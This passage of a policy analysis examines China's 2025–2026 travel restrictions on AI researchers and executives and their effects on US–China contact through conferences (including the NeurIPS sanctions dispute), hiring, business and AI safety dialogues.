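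Different bodies took these steps, for reasons that only partly overlap. Officials in three technology hubs gave the travel guidance. A company may have collected the DeepSeek passports on its own initiative. The Manus exit bans came from an economic agency that was investigating a sale. The September rules also deal with visa fraud and online scams, and they can't explain the approval requirement, because Bloomberg reported it almost four months before they took effect. 吳 describes the rules as a legal basis for the tightening that followed, but Song and Guan find no new exit-approval system in them. Article 4 does not mention relatives.

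The best evidence that these steps were connected concerns Manus. According to InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg wrote that Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the company. That would help explain the tightening during 2026, but not the guidance or the DeepSeek passport measures, which came many months before the purchase. A shared concern about American competition could have led to all of these steps without a single plan, and this seems the more cautious reading of the public evidence.

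### A trip to Sydney

An invented example makes the practical differences clearer. A senior researcher who is not an executive works at a private AI lab in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, and wants to present a paper at a conference in Sydney.

In March 2025 she could probably go to Australia. It is an American ally, but Reuters mentioned allies only in the advice to executives. If local officials applied that advice to her too, she would have to report to them before and after the trip. If she worked at DeepSeek, the company might be holding her passport, and she would have to persuade whoever kept it to let her travel.

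The Manus case of March 2026 would affect her only if she came under investigation herself. From May, she needs approval to travel to Sydney, or even to take a beach holiday in Thailand, if an agency has put her on its list. It is unclear which office would decide, how long she would wait, or whether she could appeal. A colleague whose work seems less important could travel without approval.

The September rules alone would not stop her, since presenting a paper is not in itself a violation. They let officials checking her reasons for travel ask for documents and electronic data, and they make whoever wrote her invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. Her employer would be wise to review her slides first. Song and Guan advise technology companies to set clear limits on what core technical staff may disclose abroad and keep written records. If she had once sent controlled code to a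 foreign collaborator without a licence, the commerce ministry could bar her from leaving, with no fixed end date.

Her husband and children could probably still travel with her without their own permission, because the September reports concern executives' families. If the lab promoted her to run its research, her family might need approval too, even for a short holiday without her.

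## Effects on contact between Chinese and American AI researchers

Nobody has published a count of the trips that Chinese AI leaders cancelled because of the travel guidance or the later approval requirement. The evidence on contact between Chinese and American AI researchers comes mostly from conferences, hiring, and safety talks. Other barriers, many of them American, were already reducing contact in those areas.

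### Conferences and the NeurIPS dispute

A researcher who misses a conference can still read the papers online and have a co-author present their work, but unplanned conversations and recruiting are harder to replace. Limits on founders' travel probably matter little for this contact, since founders seldom present papers. The approval requirement matters more because it can apply to ordinary researchers.

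The best-documented dispute concerns the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, run by a California-based foundation. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the foundation's handbook for that year's conference, released on 23 March 2026, barred it from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a broad American government database that lists dozens of Chinese entities. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC could no longer submit papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*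 (2026) adds that American agencies have also sanctioned two leading universities, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Wire China understood the rule to exclude collaborators of sanctioned institutions too, which would have affected some co-authors at other institutions.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it unless the rule changed. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. Two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin's summary.

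The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, accused the NeurIPS organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). On 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also said in its *Statement* (2026) that NeurIPS 2026 papers will not count as representative achievements in applications for CAST-funded projects, though it still recognises the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies evaluate them.

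NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and apologised. The conference went back to excluding only entities on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, explains that this was the old limit and that the handbook had gone beyond it, although some Chinese coverage described the list as the new rule. The organisers' explanation supports the Reuters account. They presented the change as correcting a mistake, but they may have acted under pressure from the boycott.

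The dispute therefore began when an American organisation misread US sanctions law, and the travel guidance played no part in it. The law was apparently less strict than the handbook. According to Caixin's timeline, the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that standard peer review and copyediting were allowed. In 2019, the engineering association IEEE had similarly restricted Huawei researchers, then backed down after Chinese academics objected.

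The reversal didn't end the boycott. CAST kept its position, and a Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. But the 2026 organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. All three cities are in the United States or allied countries, so the 2025 guidance would discourage Chinese executives from attending at any of them. There are no attendance figures by country yet. If fewer Chinese researchers come, the cause could be the boycott, the loss of CAST money, the approval requirement or trouble getting a visa, so a lower number would not by itself show that Beijing's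 travel limits had worked. The three-site format would also complicate a comparison with 2025.

### Company visits and deals

The evidence is weakest for business contact, even though the travel guidance was aimed mainly at executives and should have affected business contact most. The only reported cancellation of a trip to the United States was by the unnamed founder in 2024, and nobody has said whether that trip was for business.

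Companies can replace some visits with video calls, and American executives can travel to China. Companies in the two countries also learn from each other without meeting. American engineers, for example, could study DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed practices across the industry.

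Video calls are a poor substitute for travel when the work involves physical equipment. In October 2025, a group of American and Chinese former officials and experts proposed that Chinese robotics firms try out automation systems in American factories, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). This would need Chinese staff on site, and the travel guidance covered robotics executives.

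Chinese AI founders would struggle to sell their companies in the United States even if they could travel there freely. The US government has curbed private American investment in Chinese AI start-ups, and the Chinese government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

### Hiring and study

In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the education and careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek's staff could evidently do leading work with little American training, so less travel may not hurt the company much. Counting authors is an imperfect guide, though, because it gives a minor contributor the same weight as the person who had the main idea.

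In a later count, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The two results are compatible because China trains many strong researchers who never leave, while most of the leading ones who settle in America stay there.

Neither study measures the effect of the travel guidance. The people in the Carnegie sample had moved abroad years earlier, and Chinese border officers can't stop people who have already left. If anything, the controls may discourage emigrants from visiting home, as the Manus case suggests.

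The United States also tightened limits on Chinese students and scholars in 2025. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". President Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome, but problems continued for scholars. The group that met in October 2025 asked Washington to ease conference visas for Chinese researchers in AI and semiconductors and to avoid "unjustified visa denials". The refusals at Seattle followed about six months later.

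Some American universities have noticed fewer Chinese applicants. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University were now very hard to find. The professor blamed American scrutiny of contacts with China. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, and its effects seem to have outlasted it. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities".

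Joint publications provide the longest record of contact between Chinese and American AI researchers. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that cooperation between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. The decline began about six years before the travel guidance became public, so the guidance can't have started it, though it may have added to it since.

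### Talks on AI safety

Official talks on AI had nearly stopped before the guidance, and they resumed while China was tightening its travel controls. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

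Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement the following week (Malay Mail, 2026). Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

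During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (26 September 2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

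Unofficial talks continued throughout. Diplomats call a meeting "Track II" when the participants hold no government office, and "Track 1.5" when officials join them. Three such meetings are on record since the guidance became public:

- **Beijing, 28–31 October 2025.** The Track II group on the digital economy held its eighth round, with former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The Chinese side included professors and the executive secretary of the semiconductor industry association.
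- **Dubai, 15–16 November 2025.** More than 30 people attended the 13th round of a dialogue on AI and international security. They discussed loss of control over AI systems and the use of AI around nuclear weapons, according to Tsinghua University's CISS (2025), the centre that represents the Chinese side.
- **Beijing, 25 August 2026.** Chinese officials and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, as MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported.

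None of these meetings required a Chinese participant to enter the United States or an allied country. The reports don't say that the organisers chose Beijing and Dubai for that reason, but talks in those cities can continue under the 2025 guidance. The 2026 approval requirement covers any foreign destination, including Dubai, which leaves meetings inside China as the way to avoid it. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had already welcomed foreigners to China's AI conference in March 2025. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

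It is less clear whether people from Chinese AI labs took part in any of these talks. Accounts of the New York meeting name only government officials, and the Tsinghua centre names only two of the participants in Dubai, its own director and a former American defence official. The Beijing group of October 2025 recommended that "leading labs and AI safety experts" hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, and that more AI companies join such talks generally. This suggests its members thought too few labs, or none, were taking part.

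### How much the lost contact matters

Some people worry that losing contact will lead one country to misread the other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An engineer who has seen similar failures might recognise the malfunction, and a foreign counterpart would be more likely to believe that engineer if they already knew each other. The incident channel could carry this explanation, but officials on both sides would still need to judge whether it was true.

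Contact also gives each government information. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This is a good reason for Americans to attend, but also a reason for Beijing to keep its best-informed people at home.

China and the United States both have a legitimate interest in keeping AI knowledge secret. The United States restricts chip exports to protect its lead in AI, and its companies don't give rivals their unpublished training methods. Semafor reports that some American sceptics of the official talks think a dialogue could backfire.

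The most useful safety exchanges may need little secret information. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices that leaves out export controls and access to American models. Two labs could compare how they test a model for dangerous cyber skills without revealing how they trained it. Much of this could happen through published papers, video calls or meetings in Beijing.

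MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send technical experts, and note that the 2024 Geneva talks stalled. China's travel limits could do the most harm by keeping such experts away, because the people who know most about how advanced models fail often work at the labs whose staff now need approval to travel. The harm would be small if officials routinely approved trips to safety meetings, but it is unclear from the reports on travel approvals whether they do.

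If officials still require a briefing after each trip, even approved travellers may be wary of talking frankly about a failed safety test. In describing what cooperation with the United States would require, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote on 14 May 2026 that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification for securitizing" scientific exchange or talent mobility. Bloomberg reported the approval requirement twelve days later.
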